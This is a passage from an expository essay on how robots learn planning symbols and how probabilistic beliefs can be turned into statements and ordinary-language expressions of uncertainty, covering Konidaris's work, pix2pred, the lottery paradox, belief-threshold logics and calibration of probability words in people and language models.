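Exact sets work badly when a robot has to learn them from experience. In a simulated playroom, a hand had to be within 0.05 units of a button to press it, and the skill for moving the hand stopped it within exactly that distance. A small error in either learned boundary would make a workable plan look impossible.

Konidaris and colleagues therefore replaced the sets with probabilities, an idea they had introduced in *Symbol Acquisition for Probabilistic High-Level Planning* (2015). The precondition becomes a function that gives, for each state, the probability that the skill can start there. The image becomes a probability distribution over the states in which the robot may find itself afterwards. The probability that the robot can execute the whole plan is then

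$$\prod_{j=1}^{n}\int P(s\in I_{o_j})\,Z_{j-1}(s)\,ds$$

where *Z*₀ is the distribution over starting states and each later *Z* is the distribution after another successful skill. The integral averages the chance of starting the next skill over all the places the robot might be.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the robot can always start driving to the door. The drive leaves it squarely in front of the door with probability 0.8 and at an angle with probability 0.2. The robot can always start a push from squarely in front, and the learned function gives a probability of 0.5 that it can start one from an angle. The probability that it can start the push is therefore 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. If it can then start driving through with probability 0.8, it can execute the whole plan with probability 1 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

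This figure mixes two kinds of uncertainty. The 0.2 reflects how unreliably the robot drives, while the 0.5 reflects a lack of data, since a push from a given angle either can start or can't.

### A bottle, a cooler and a cupboard

Konidaris and colleagues tested the method on Anathema Device, a wheeled robot with two arms and a depth camera. The room contained a cooler, a cupboard, a bottle, and a switch for a bright light inside the cupboard. The robot had ten skills: driving to either container, opening and closing each, turning the switch on and off, and picking up and putting down the bottle.

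The room had constraints that nobody had written into the robot's skills. The robot needed both hands to open a container, so it could not open one while holding the bottle. The open cupboard door hid the switch. With the light on, glare stopped the camera from reading the printed tags that guided the arm inside the cupboard.

The researchers had the robot execute 167 skills, which they selected by hand to cover the possibilities evenly. They compressed each state to 30 numbers: 15 for the shapes in the depth images, 3 for the robot's position and heading, and 12 for the joints of its arms. The robot derived its symbols, and 12 rules for using them, from these data. Under one rule, opening the cupboard requires symbol1, symbol3 and symbol4, and makes symbol5 true and symbol4 false.

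The researchers then gave the robot two tasks. In the first, it had to move the bottle from the cooler to the cupboard, starting with both containers shut and the light on. A standard planning program found a plan in 5 milliseconds. The robot opened the cooler but left the bottle there, drove to the cupboard, turned off the light, opened the cupboard, and only then went back for the bottle. The second task, moving the bottle the other way, took 4 milliseconds to plan, and the robot again opened both containers before picking up the bottle. Aligning the depth images took much longer, up to 45 seconds.

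Some of the learned rules were wrong. In one, driving from the cooler to the cupboard has a 4% chance of flipping the light switch. This never happens; the error arose because the compression distorted one recorded image. In another, opening the cooler has an 8% chance of failure, which is accurate because in one of 13 attempts the robot pushed the lid too hard and it bounced shut. The two numbers look alike in the robot's memory, so a program could translate both rules into flawless English and still produce a false sentence from the first.

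The evidence comes from a single room, two test tasks and hand-picked training data. But it shows that a robot can derive a usable vocabulary from its own abilities, and the order of the robot's actions is hard to explain unless the symbols captured the constraints.

### Does symbol3 have a name?

The planner didn't need names for its symbols, so the researchers had to work out afterwards what each one meant. They drew 200 samples from each symbol's distribution, turned them into images, and averaged the images. Many of the averaged images were easy to label. Symbol1's showed the robot standing in front of the cupboard, and symbol5's showed the cupboard with its door open.

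Symbol3 is harder to interpret. It refers to a distribution over the arms' joint angles, centred on the folded position the arms return to after every skill unless the robot is holding something. When it is, it keeps the arm high to avoid collisions. Folded arms therefore always went with empty hands in the training data, and symbol3 appears in the rules wherever the robot needs its hands free. The researchers label it "arm stowed" in one place and read it as "not carrying an object" in another.

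Neither "hands empty" nor "arms stowed" fully captures what symbol3 means. If somebody takes the bottle out of the raised gripper, the hands are empty but symbol3 is false. If somebody wedges a bottle into the folded gripper, symbol3 is true but the hands are full. "Arms stowed" gets both cases right, but it leaves out that the rules use this arm position as a sign of empty hands. English has no word for such a position, because people can feel whether they are holding something. The most accurate translation is a sentence or two about when the robot folds its arms, and it would become inaccurate if an engineer changed the folding routine.

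A symbol with a clear name can also produce a strange sentence. The robot has no symbol for the bottle being in the cupboard, so its rule for picking the bottle up there requires symbol11, which means that the cooler is empty. There is one bottle and three possible places, so a bottle that is in neither the cooler nor the gripper must be in the cupboard. Translated literally, the rule is that the robot can take the bottle out of the cupboard because the cooler is empty. This is accurate but would confuse anyone who did not know about the three places. The rule would also mislead the robot if someone carried the bottle out of the room.

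These mismatches follow from the method. Konidaris and colleagues describe a robot that could cross the same room with either of two sets of skills. Skills that drive it to the middle of a wall require symbols such as "at left wall", while skills that make it follow the walls until it reaches a corner or a door require symbols such as "lower left corner". A learned symbol will have a human name only if people happen to draw the same distinction, often because they do similar things with the same objects.

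Anathema's symbols also lack reusable parts like those in Open(door). Symbol5 means that the cupboard is open, but no part of it means "open" on its own, so the robot can't reuse that part for the cooler. Konidaris and colleagues left symbols with reusable parts for later work, and noted that without them a robot in an office would have to learn separately about picking up every object in every location.

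### Predicates from vision-language models

A predicate is the reusable part of a statement, such as "Open" in Open(door). Vision-language models, which are networks trained on images and text together, can quickly supply predicates that already have English names. *From Pixels to Predicates* (Athalye, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) used such a model to build a planning vocabulary for Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm.

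The pix2pred system starts from a few demonstrations that people recorded from their own point of view. The researchers supply the robot's skills, such as "wipe" and "dump", and a few predicates for stating goals. A vision-language model takes the images from before and after each skill and outputs statements that might matter, such as NoObjectsOnTop(table). The program then replaces the specific table with a variable, so the predicate applies to any table. In most of the test domains, this produced more than 100 predicates.

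The model then labels each statement true or false for each image. Next, a search program builds a small vocabulary by repeatedly adding the predicate that most improves planning on the demonstrations. This lets it choose between near-synonyms such as "NextTo" and "Touching" based on which one the model labels more reliably. For a new task, the model converts the camera images into a list of true statements, which an ordinary planner uses to make a plan.

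In the real-world tests, the researchers compared pix2pred with ViLa, a method in which the vision-language model sees the demonstrations and writes the plan directly. They ran 15 trials per task and counted how often each system produced a correct plan.

| Task | pix2pred | ViLa with demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing and wiping a table | 15 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| Operating a juicer | 10 of 15 | 5 of 15 |

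ViLa handled new objects and backgrounds fairly well but did badly when a goal required combining steps from different demonstrations. In a simulated burger-making task, it failed when the robot started out holding something, because no demonstration had started that way. Pix2pred had invented the predicate HandEmpty, so its planner put the object down first.

Selecting predicates by testing them against planning was essential. When the researchers kept every predicate the vision-language model suggested, the system failed completely. When they let the model choose, it kept useful predicates such as "Cooked" but added redundant ones such as "Raw" and "Available", and performance dropped.

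Every failure in the real-world tests occurred because the model gave a wrong answer about whether a statement was true of the image, and the planner then reasoned correctly from a false premise. Athalye and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash for these tests. Much stronger models have since replaced it, so the error rate may well be lower now, but the kind of error would be the same. The system also treats the answer "unknown" as "false", so its planner cannot distinguish a table that has something on it from a table that is not clearly visible to the camera. In Shakey, an "unknown" entry instead made the robot go and take a picture.

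HandEmpty and symbol3 play similar roles in their planners, but they are grounded in different ways. Symbol3 began as a pattern in the robot's own attempts to use its skills, which determined what the symbol covers. People looked for a name for it later, and its meaning is obscure to a listener. HandEmpty began as a name, and a vision-language model's output determines which images it is true of. A listener will understand "hand empty" at once, but may not notice if the model applies it differently from a person.

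Several projects try to combine the two. Athalye and colleagues describe VisualPredicator and SkillWrapper, which also get predicates from vision-language models but then have the robot try its skills and learn from how successes differ from failures. The group suggests that these methods could correct a vocabulary that pix2pred produced from demonstrations. *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models* (2025) also combines learned predicates with pretrained models, while *Bilevel Planning with Learned Symbolic Abstractions from Interaction Data* (2026) takes its symbols from the robot's own interactions. *Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning* (2025) reverses the order that Konidaris and colleagues used by first learning symbols from raw demonstrations, then using them to divide the task into parts and train a skill for each.

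Pix2pred also leaves the anchoring problem to its users, who have to list the relevant objects for every new task and give each a phrase that singles it out in the images, such as "blue mop". There may be no such phrase for either of two identical white cups that have just swapped places.

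## Whether probabilities can be turned into statements

A robot with well-grounded symbols still has to decide what to assert when it is unsure whether a symbol applies. Pix2pred's planner avoided this decision by treating "unknown" as "false". A robot with a belief state assigns a probability to every statement. Its designers could have it assert every statement that is probable enough, report all the probabilities, or report only some of them.

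### The objections of 1969

McCarthy and Hayes agreed that a reasoning program would eventually need statements about the probabilities of events, but they opposed attaching a probability to every sentence in its memory. They did not see how to give a sentence containing a quantifier ("every" or "some"), such as "every door on this floor is unlocked", a probability that matches how convinced people are of it. They also objected that people ordinarily lack the information to assign the numbers, so a notation that required these numbers would not meet their criterion of epistemological adequacy.

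As a substitute, they sketched operators that contain no numbers. Suppose a program plans to telephone somebody who is at home. The call could fail because the page is missing from the telephone book, somebody has inked out the number, or the telephone system is down, and nobody can list every such reason. The programmer therefore writes that dialling the number of a person at home *normally* leads to a conversation. If a conversation is consistent with everything else in memory, the program may conclude that it will *probably* take place. The program can't draw that conclusion if its memory also contains the fact that the telephone system is broken.

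Another of McCarthy and Hayes's rules applies when some premises together imply a conclusion. A program that has "probably" in front of each premise may put "probably" in front of the conclusion, however many premises there are. McCarthy and Hayes foresaw that a program might then conclude that a sentence is probably true and that its negation is probably true, and so that a contradiction is probably true. They wanted that result to start a search for the contradiction in memory. They also warned that the whole scheme was tentative and might prove useless.

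### A parcel in one of 100 lockers

The obvious way to give "probably" a definite meaning is to set a threshold. The delivery robot could, for example, assert every statement in which its credence is at least 0.95. Flaminio, Godo and colleagues (2025), in *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change*, trace this rule to the philosopher Richard Foley, who called it the Lockean thesis.

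The robot knows that a parcel is in exactly one of 100 lockers, and each locker is equally likely. Its credence that the parcel is not in locker 1 is 0.99, which meets its threshold for assertion, so it asserts "the parcel is not in locker 1". The same reasoning applies to every other locker. Together, the 100 assertions imply that the parcel is in no locker, which contradicts what the robot knows. Raising the threshold does not help, because 0.999 fails in the same way with 1,000 lockers. The philosopher Henry Kyburg published this puzzle in 1961 as the lottery paradox, with tickets in place of lockers.

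Under McCarthy and Hayes's rule, the robot would now search its memory for the mistaken premise, but it would not find one because the evidence for each of the 100 statements is equally good. *Probabilistic Acceptance* (Kyburg, 2013), written in the 1990s, gives a similar case from science. A scientist can be sure that any given measurement lies within three standard deviations of the true value, and just as sure that at least one in a thousand does not, without having grounds to reject any particular one.

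The robot could refuse to assert any of the 100 statements, but then it could not do ordinary things. If it needs an empty locker for a second parcel, it should simply go to locker 37. *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* likewise argues that people who buy a lottery ticket should carry on with their lives on the assumption that they will not win. It also cites a proof by the computer scientist David Poole that every theory of such default conclusions has to give up some attractive principle. A theory could, for example, give up the rule that a reasoner may join any two beliefs with "and".

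### Counting the premises

Kyburg gives up that rule. The robot keeps all 100 statements but may not combine them freely. What it may do instead follows from a short theorem. If each of *k* statements has a credence of at least 1 − ε, then

$$P(A_1 \wedge A_2 \wedge \dots \wedge A_k) \geq 1 - k\varepsilon$$

The chance that at least one of the *k* statements is false is no more than the sum of their separate chances of being false, and so at most *k*ε, whether or not the statements are independent. The bound is exact for the lockers, where the credence that the parcel is in none of the first five is 0.95. When ε is 0.01, it takes at least 100 premises to produce a contradiction.

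A robot can therefore rely on any single accepted statement and everything that follows from it. It can also rely on small groups of statements together, with a known limit on how much credence is lost. Shakey needed about five premises to prove that it could go through a door. If each had a credence of 0.99, the conclusion would have a credence of at least 0.95. For all 170 formulas in Shakey's memory, the same calculation guarantees nothing, and if the errors were independent, the chance that all 170 were true would be 0.18. An engineer could reasonably believe any one of the formulas without believing that all of them were true. To reason this way, a planner must count its premises, which Shakey's did not do.

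Other replies let the robot freely combine the statements it accepts, but restrict which ones it accepts. For example, it could accept each probable statement unless it contradicts those already accepted. If the robot started from locker 1, it would rule out 99 lockers and conclude that the parcel is in locker 100, which has a credence of only 0.01. If it started from locker 100, it would conclude that the parcel is in locker 1, which has the same credence.

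The method in Choh Man Teng's *Possible World Partition Sequences* (2013) calculates each new credence by assuming that the earlier conclusions are true. As the robot rules out lockers, its credence for each remaining one rises. With a threshold of 0.95, the robot stops after ruling out 81 lockers. It then believes that the parcel is in one of the last 19, although its original credence in that statement was 0.19.

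### Beliefs that survive new evidence

The philosopher Hannes Leitgeb asks for more than a high credence. In his theory, a statement ψ is stable if its credence stays above a threshold *r* whatever compatible evidence arrives:

$$P(\psi \mid \varphi) > r \quad \text{for every } \varphi \text{ that is consistent with } \psi \text{ and has } P(\varphi) > 0$$

If *r* is one half, the statement "the parcel is not in locker 1" fails the test, because the robot's credence in it would fall from 0.99 to 0.5 if the robot learned that the parcel is in locker 1 or locker 2. The other 99 statements fail in the same way, so the robot believes none of them and the contradiction disappears. According to *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (2025), one of Leitgeb's arguments is that stable beliefs minimise the error in approximating credences by yes-or-no beliefs, which is the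 translation at issue here.

Stable beliefs are possible when the evidence is lopsided. Flaminio and colleagues prove that a threshold between one half and 1 can give a set of beliefs that the robot may combine freely, and that goes beyond certainties, only under one condition. Some possibility has to be more probable than all the less probable ones put together. Their example has four possibilities, which could be four lockers:

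| Locker | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credence that it holds the parcel | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.05 |

With a threshold of 0.6, the robot believes that the parcel is in locker 3, and everything else it believes follows from that. With a threshold of 0.9, its strongest belief is that the parcel is in locker 2 or 3. A threshold of 0.65 fails because the robot believes "locker 2 or 3" (probability 0.90) and "not locker 2" (0.70), but not their consequence, "locker 3" (0.60). With 100 equally likely lockers, the robot can safely combine its beliefs freely only if the threshold is above 0.99, and it then believes only what it knew at the start.

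The same proof shows that the required credence rises with the number of possibilities the robot's strongest belief leaves open. If it leaves *n* open, each of them has to be more probable than everything the belief excludes, so the belief needs a credence above *n*/(*n* + 1). For example, if the robot's strongest belief is that the parcel is in one of nine particular lockers, that belief needs a credence above 0.9.

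*Belief Revision from Probability* (2023) rejects Leitgeb's requirement, partly because it puts implausible limits on what anyone can believe at a given time. In the four-locker example, "the parcel is in locker 3" is stable at first. It stops being stable if the robot also considers whether a light upstairs is on, a separate question with a credence of 0.5. The evidence "the light is on, or the parcel is not in locker 3" is compatible with locker 3 but lowers its credence to 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. The robot then has to settle for the weaker belief "locker 2 or 3". A second irrelevant question of this kind leaves it with no beliefs except certainties. Under this rule, a robot that keeps track of thousands of facts would assert very little unless its designers decided which questions to consider together.

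### Thresholds that depend on the stakes

A robot should act on a statement with credence *p* if *p* times the gain from being right exceeds (1 − *p*) times the loss from being wrong. At a credence of 0.75, it should act whenever the loss is less than three times the gain. Kyburg therefore ties acceptance to a range of circumstances. If the ratio of loss to gain always lies between 1:3 and 3:1, a credence of 0.75 leads to the same decisions as certainty, and the robot may treat the statement as true.

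The delivery robot's credence that the door is open was 0.75. If trying the door saves two minutes when it is open and wastes one when it is shut, the robot can accept "the door is open" and stop calculating. If the door is made of glass and the robot drives at it fast, a mistake may do 100 times as much harm as success does good, and the robot needs a credence above 0.99 to accept the same statement. Whether a credence of 0.75 is enough therefore depends on the task, and an investigator who finds "the door is open" in the robot's log has to know which task the robot accepted it for.

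Even if acceptance depends on the stakes, Kyburg still needs the limit on combining statements to resolve the paradox, because low stakes would allow all 100 statements about the lockers. The two ideas are connected. If two statements are each safe to act on at stakes of up to about 100 to 1, their conjunction is safe only up to about 50 to 1.

A threshold also affects how the robot updates its probabilities when a person tells it something. Suppose the threshold is 0.9 and somebody says that the parcel, which is in one of four lockers, is not in locker 3. Flaminio and colleagues would raise the robot's credence in that statement from 0.4 to exactly 0.9, the smallest change that makes the robot believe it. The probability for locker 2 then rises to 0.675, and the probability for locker 3 falls to 0.1. Ordinary conditioning would reduce the probability for locker 3 to zero, and if the person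 was wrong, Bayes's rule could never raise it again.

### Stating the probabilities themselves

"My credence that the parcel is in locker 1 is 0.01" is also a statement, true or false depending on the robot's actual credence. A hundred such statements, one for each locker, are consistent with one another and with the fact that the parcel is in one of the lockers. The paradox arises only when the robot leaves out the number and says of each locker that the parcel is not in it.

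The computer scientist Nils Nilsson worked out a logic for such statements in 1986. Bacchus (2013), in *On Probability Distributions Over Possible Worlds*, a paper written in the 1980s, explains how it works. A possible world is a consistent assignment of true or false to every sentence. The robot spreads its probability over the possible worlds, and the probability of a sentence is the total for the worlds in which it is true. With two basic facts there are four worlds:

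| World | Probability |
|---|---|
| Door open, Mike in | 0.5 |
| Door open, Mike out | 0.1 |
| Door shut, Mike in | 0.2 |
| Door shut, Mike out | 0.2 |

"The door is open or Mike is in" is true in the first three worlds, so its probability is 0.8.

A 1964 result by the logician Haim Gaifman partly answers the first objection of McCarthy and Hayes. Gaifman showed that all sentences with quantifiers can be given coherent probabilities. For example, "some door is unlocked" must be at least as probable as "door 12 is unlocked", and "every door is unlocked" at most as probable. But coherent probabilities may not match how strongly people believe the sentences. If a building has 200 doors, each unlocked with an independent probability of 0.99, "every door is unlocked" has a probability of only 0.13, yet a caretaker would still say with confidence that the doors are unlocked.

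The caretaker probably means something statistical, such as "more than 90% of the doors are unlocked". Bacchus shows that a probability attached to a sentence can't easily express this. Attaching 0.9 to "every door is unlocked" fails because a single door that the robot knows to be locked brings the probability to zero. Requiring a credence above 0.9 for each door separately also fails, because the locked door doesn't meet that threshold.

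Rules of thumb have a related problem. If the designers translate "doors are normally open" and "fire doors are normally shut" into credences close to 1 for every individual door, the robot cannot be confident that door 12 is a fire door. Otherwise, it would have to be almost certain that door 12 is open, because it is a door, and almost certain that it is shut, because it is a fire door. Bacchus derives an upper limit of about 0.5 for such a credence, using the example of birds and penguins.

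In 1990, the computer scientist Joseph Halpern distinguished two kinds of probability statement. "More than 90% of doors are unlocked" is about a door picked at random from the building, and it can be true even if one door is known to be locked. "Door 12 is unlocked with probability 0.9" is about how the robot spreads its credence over possible worlds. A language with both kinds of statement can distinguish a general claim about the building's doors from the robot's uncertainty about one of them.

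The second objection, that nobody has the numbers, is weaker against a language of this sort because its sentences need not contain exact values. *Real-time and Probabilistic Temporal Logics* (2010) describes a language by Halpern and others that can express, for instance, that one event is at least twice as probable as another. However, such sentences can be hard for a program to reason with. Once quantifiers are added, no procedure can always determine whether a sentence is valid, and no complete set of proof rules exists. Ordinary logic with quantifiers has only the first limitation.

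Kyburg also disputes that the numbers are missing. Nobody has statistics on a new coin that will be tossed once and then destroyed, but there are plenty on coins in general. Likewise, a robot that meets a new door can use data about doors in general. Its designers still have to choose which group of doors to use, and that choice can change the probability. Counting only doors at night lowered the delivery robot's credence from 0.75 to 0.25. Kyburg concedes that nobody has definitively solved the problem of choosing the group.

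### Probabilities in the situation calculus

Nilsson's worlds stand still, while a robot's credences change whenever it moves or looks. Bacchus, Halpern and Levesque, in *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus*, published in 1999, added credences to McCarthy's notation for actions. Each situation *s*′ that the robot considers possible when it is in *s* has a weight *p*(*s*′, *s*). The robot's degree of belief in a statement is the share of the total weight that belongs to situations where the statement is true:

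$$\text{Bel}(\varphi,s)=\frac{\sum_{s':\,\varphi(s')}p(s',s)}{\sum_{s'}p(s',s)}$$

An imprecise action is, in their account, a choice among exact actions that the robot cannot tell apart. If it tries to advance 3 metres, it may actually move 2.8 or 3.2. The designers supply a likelihood ℓ(*a*′, *s*′) for each exact action *a*′ in each situation *s*′. When the robot does *a* in *s*, the new weights are

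$$p(do(a',s'),\,do(a,s)) = p(s',s)\times \ell(a',s')$$

for every *a*′ that is possible in *s*′ and that the robot can't distinguish from *a*. All other situations get zero. Here do(*a*, *s*) means the situation that results from doing *a* in *s*.

The same rule covers sensing. In one of their examples, a robot on a line has a sensor that gives its true position with probability 0.5 and is off by one unit in either direction with probability 0.25 each. The robot starts out believing that it is probably at 10, and the sensor twice reads 11:

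| Position | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before sensing | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| After one reading of 11 | 0 | 0 | 4/7 | 2/7 | 1/7 |
| After a second reading of 11 | 0 | 0 | 4/9 | 4/9 | 1/9 |

For the first reading, position 10 has weight 1/2 × 1/4 = 4/32, position 11 has weight 1/8 × 1/2 = 2/32, and position 12 has weight 1/8 × 1/4 = 1/32. Dividing each weight by the total, 7/32, gives the second row. Bayes's rule gives the same figures, and Bacchus and colleagues prove that the two methods agree whenever the reading depends only on the quantity sensed and sensing changes nothing else.

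Their account also handles cases in which a careless use of Bayes's rule gives the wrong answer. Suppose a camera can detect a parcel only if the light is on, and the robot considers the four combinations of parcel and light equally likely. If the camera detects the parcel, the light must be on. A program that conditions only on "there is a parcel" leaves the probability that the light is on at 0.5, because it ignores how the robot learned about the parcel.

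Because all of this is expressed in sentences, the robot's memory can hold facts that ordinary probabilistic networks express poorly, such as that one of two conditions holds. The robot can also derive general statements about its own credences. For example, suppose a fragile object breaks with probability 0.8 when dropped. If the robot was sure that it was holding a cup and that the cup was intact, then after dropping it, the robot's credence that the cup is broken is 0.8 times its earlier credence that the cup was fragile.

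The 1969 objection about missing numbers still partly applies here, because someone has to supply the likelihoods and the starting weights. An engineer can measure a sensor's errors by parking the robot at a known spot and taking a thousand readings, but the starting weights often come from judgement.

Later work has extended this line of research. *Reasoning about Discrete and Continuous Noisy Sensors and Effectors in Dynamical Systems* (2018) covers continuous quantities, which the 1999 account could only approximate. *A Dual-Threshold Probabilistic Knowing Value Logic* (2026) cites a 2025 framework for verifying programs based on a robot's beliefs. *Reasoning About Probabilities, Actions, and Knowledge in Fuzzy Modal Logic* (2026) replaces true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1.

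*Probabilistic Epistemic Dynamic Agentive Logic* (2026) deals with uncertainty about what a program will do when it runs. Its drawback, which the paper acknowledges, is a rule of inference that needs infinitely many premises, so no computer can apply it directly. *Probabilistic Extension of Neuro-Symbolic AGI Robots based on Belnap's Typed Intensional FOL* (2026) comes closest to McCarthy's aim. It proposes that when a fact is missing from a robot's memory, the robot calculate the probability that the fact is true and store the result as a sentence it knows. The robot could then use the sentence in its deductions and explanations.

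### Stating only some of the probabilities

A robot that reports to people has to be brief, and the natural short report gives one credence per fact. If it gives 0.5 for each of two doors, A and B, the report fits a shared lock as well as independent doors:

| | Both open | Only A open | Only B open | Both shut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lock controls both doors | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| The doors are independent | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

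A route through both doors succeeds with probability 0.5 in the first case and 0.25 in the second. If another route works with probability 0.4, the robot should choose the doors in the first case and the other route in the second. Someone told only the two credences can't predict or check the robot's choice.

High credences in two statements leave less room for the probability that both are true to vary. If the robot reports a probability of 0.99 that each of two doors is open, then by Kyburg's bound the probability that both are open is between 0.98 and 0.99.

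Adding a credence for every pair of facts is not enough either. Suppose each of three doors is open with probability 0.5, and any two are both open with probability 0.25. The probability that all three are open is then 0.25 if the robot is sure that an odd number of doors is open, but 0 if it is sure that the number is even.

A complete report gives a probability for every combination of facts. Twenty yes-or-no facts have 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. The probabilities add up to 1, so the last one follows from the others and the report needs 1,048,575 numbers. Reading them aloud at one per second would take about twelve days.

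A general sentence can often replace most of the numbers. "The parcel is equally likely to be in any of the 100 lockers" conveys the whole belief state. If the 20 facts are independent, a complete report needs only their 20 credences and a statement that they are independent. If each fact depends directly on at most two earlier ones, 80 numbers and a list of the dependencies are enough. Bacchus and colleagues note that when a robot's belief about its position follows a bell curve, as in the standard method of Kalman filtering, the mean and the variance describe it completely. These short reports are exact only if the belief state has the structure they describe.

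Sentences can express everything in a belief state about a finite set of facts, provided they include the probabilities, though some belief states need a very long report. No rule can turn every credence above a fixed level short of certainty into a plain statement, let the robot combine those statements freely, and always avoid contradictions. Separate credences alone are also not enough to reconstruct a belief state. A short report mainly loses the connections between facts, but the robot can choose which connections to keep. If its route goes through two doors, for example, "both doors are open with probability 0.25" is more useful than a separate probability for each door.

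## Expressing uncertainty in ordinary words

After a robot chooses which credence to report, it has to express it in words that the listener can turn back into roughly the same number. When the delivery robot says "probably open", the porter may infer a probability well above or below the robot's 0.75.

### "A serious possibility"

In March 1951, an American intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". A few days later, a State Department official asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that produced the estimate, what odds the phrase stood for. Kent had meant about 65 to 35 for an attack, while the official and his staff had thought it meant much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Kent (1964) recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* that this disagreement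 within the board troubled him even more than the misunderstanding with the State Department.

With one ally, Kent drew up a fixed vocabulary:

| Phrase | Chance | Give or take |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 6% |
| Probable | 75% | 12% |
| Chances about even | 50% | 10% |
| Probably not | 30% | 10% |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 5% |

Kent kept "possible" out of the table. He wanted analysts to use it only for things that were neither certain nor ruled out and whose odds nobody could estimate, and to use it without adjectives such as "serious". This rule would let a robot with a credence of 0.5 indicate whether it has any evidence. If it had never looked at the door, it would say that the door is possibly open. After forty camera readings split evenly between open and closed, it would say that the chances are about even.

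Kent's vocabulary did not become standard. He called his opponents "poets", but he conceded their point that many readers are poets too, and will miss the intended meaning however carefully the writer picks the word.

### The climate panel's vocabulary

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for policymakers, later adopted a similar scale, and psychologists tested whether readers understood it. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, gave 223 volunteers 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report. The volunteers estimated the probability each sentence was meant to convey, and the lowest and highest values it could have been meant to convey.

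Some volunteers saw only the sentences, while others could open the panel's table of definitions at any time by clicking a button. The researchers then counted how many volunteers gave a range that lay entirely within the official one:

| Phrase | Official meaning | Without definitions | With definitions one click away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | over 90% | 3.1% | 6.0% |
| Likely | over 66% | 7.7% | 16.4% |
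| Unlikely | under 33% | 9.2% | 23.9% |
| Very unlikely | under 10% | 4.6% | 7.5% |

This is a strict test, since somebody who took "very likely" to mean 85% to 97% would fail it. But the volunteers' single best estimates were also often outside the official ranges, with errors towards the middle of the scale. Most volunteers also put at least one pair of phrases in the wrong order.

Mother Jones' *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014) reports that members of the public took "very unlikely" to mean 41% on average. The researchers made some of their test sentences by changing "likely" to "unlikely" and adding "not", and these double negatives could have confused people. However, Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same phrase.

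Putting the numbers in the sentence works better than putting them in a separate table. In a later study by Budescu's group, more than 11,000 people in 24 countries read sentences from the panel's report. According to Fordham University, most of them took "very likely" to mean around 70%. Adding a numerical range beside the words doubled the rate of correct readings for the most extreme phrases. A robot's designers should therefore have it say "probably open, about 75%" instead of relying on a glossary in the manual, so that the porter gets the definition when it is needed.

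A glossary would also conflict with some that are already in use. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* sets out the scales of several organisations, and a probability of 63% is "likely" on NATO's scale but "about as likely as not" on the climate panel's.

A listener may also interpret the same word differently in different situations. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies in which "possible" covered probabilities from 17% to 89%. People took the word to mean a higher probability when it referred to deafness than to insomnia, even though the two conditions were equally common. If the robot says "I may hit the door", the porter will probably infer a higher chance when the door is glass. Numbers are also open to interpretation, though less so. Listeners take a round figure such as 75% as approximate, but 76.3% suggests a precision that a robot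 with a guessed prior does not have.

### How language models use the same words

When a language model writes the robot's sentences, it matters how both the model and the listener use probability words. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to give a number from 0 to 100 for each of eleven phrases, and compared the answers with averages from 20 studies of people. The models put the phrases in the same order as people did and gave nearly the same numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people.

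The models also gave somewhat higher numbers than people for most other phrases. Their numbers for "likely" and "unlikely" averaged about five points higher. If a model describes a fault as "unlikely", a human reader will therefore tend to assume a lower probability than the number the model gave for that word.

Petridis and colleagues also tested whether each model was self-consistent. They gave it a random number and asked for a phrase to express it, then asked in a separate query what number the phrase stood for. A model that always answered 50 would be off by 25 points on average. GPT-5.5 was off by 4.5 points and Claude Opus 4.5 by 6.6, but four models, most of them small, were off by more than 25. Mistral 7B's answers were statistically indistinguishable from chance. Many robots run networks of about this size, so their designers cannot assume that results for the largest models also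 apply to smaller ones.

Even a model that defines a phrase much as people do may use it in the wrong places. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, had GPT-4o add uncertainty phrases to its answers to science questions. They then calculated which number for each phrase would best predict whether the answer was correct:

| Phrase | Value that best predicts GPT-4o's correctness | Average human reading |
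|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| Very likely | 0.36 | 0.85 |
| Likely | 0.00 | 0.66 |

These values are weights in a prediction formula, so the zero does not mean that every answer with "likely" was wrong. The weights also do not show how GPT-4o understands the phrases. In the test by Petridis and colleagues, it converted numbers to phrases and back with an average error of only 7 points. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem in a newer model, GPT-5 mini. On one set of hard factual questions, the confidence its wording conveyed differed from its accuracy by an average of 48 percentage points. Telling the model to hedge when it was unsure reduced the gap to 34 points.

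### Calibration and faithful expression

Duan and Tao measured calibration, which is how closely a speaker's stated confidence matches how often the speaker is right. A calibrated robot that says "75%" on 100 occasions will be right on about 75 of them. Faithful expression means that the stated confidence matches the speaker's own probabilities, whether or not those probabilities are accurate.

The delivery robot's statements can be faithful or well calibrated without being both. At night, when most doors are shut, one "open" report from its camera should give the robot a credence of 0.25 that the door is open, instead of 0.75. If nobody has told the robot about the difference at night, it computes 0.75, says "75%" and drives toward the door. Its statement is faithful to its credence but badly calibrated, because the door will be open only one time in four.

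An engineer could fix this by correcting only the speech program, so that at night the robot says "25%". Its statements would then be calibrated but no longer faithful, because the planner would still use 0.75. A porter who hears "25%" would have a better estimate for the door but would expect the robot to stop, when it would drive on.

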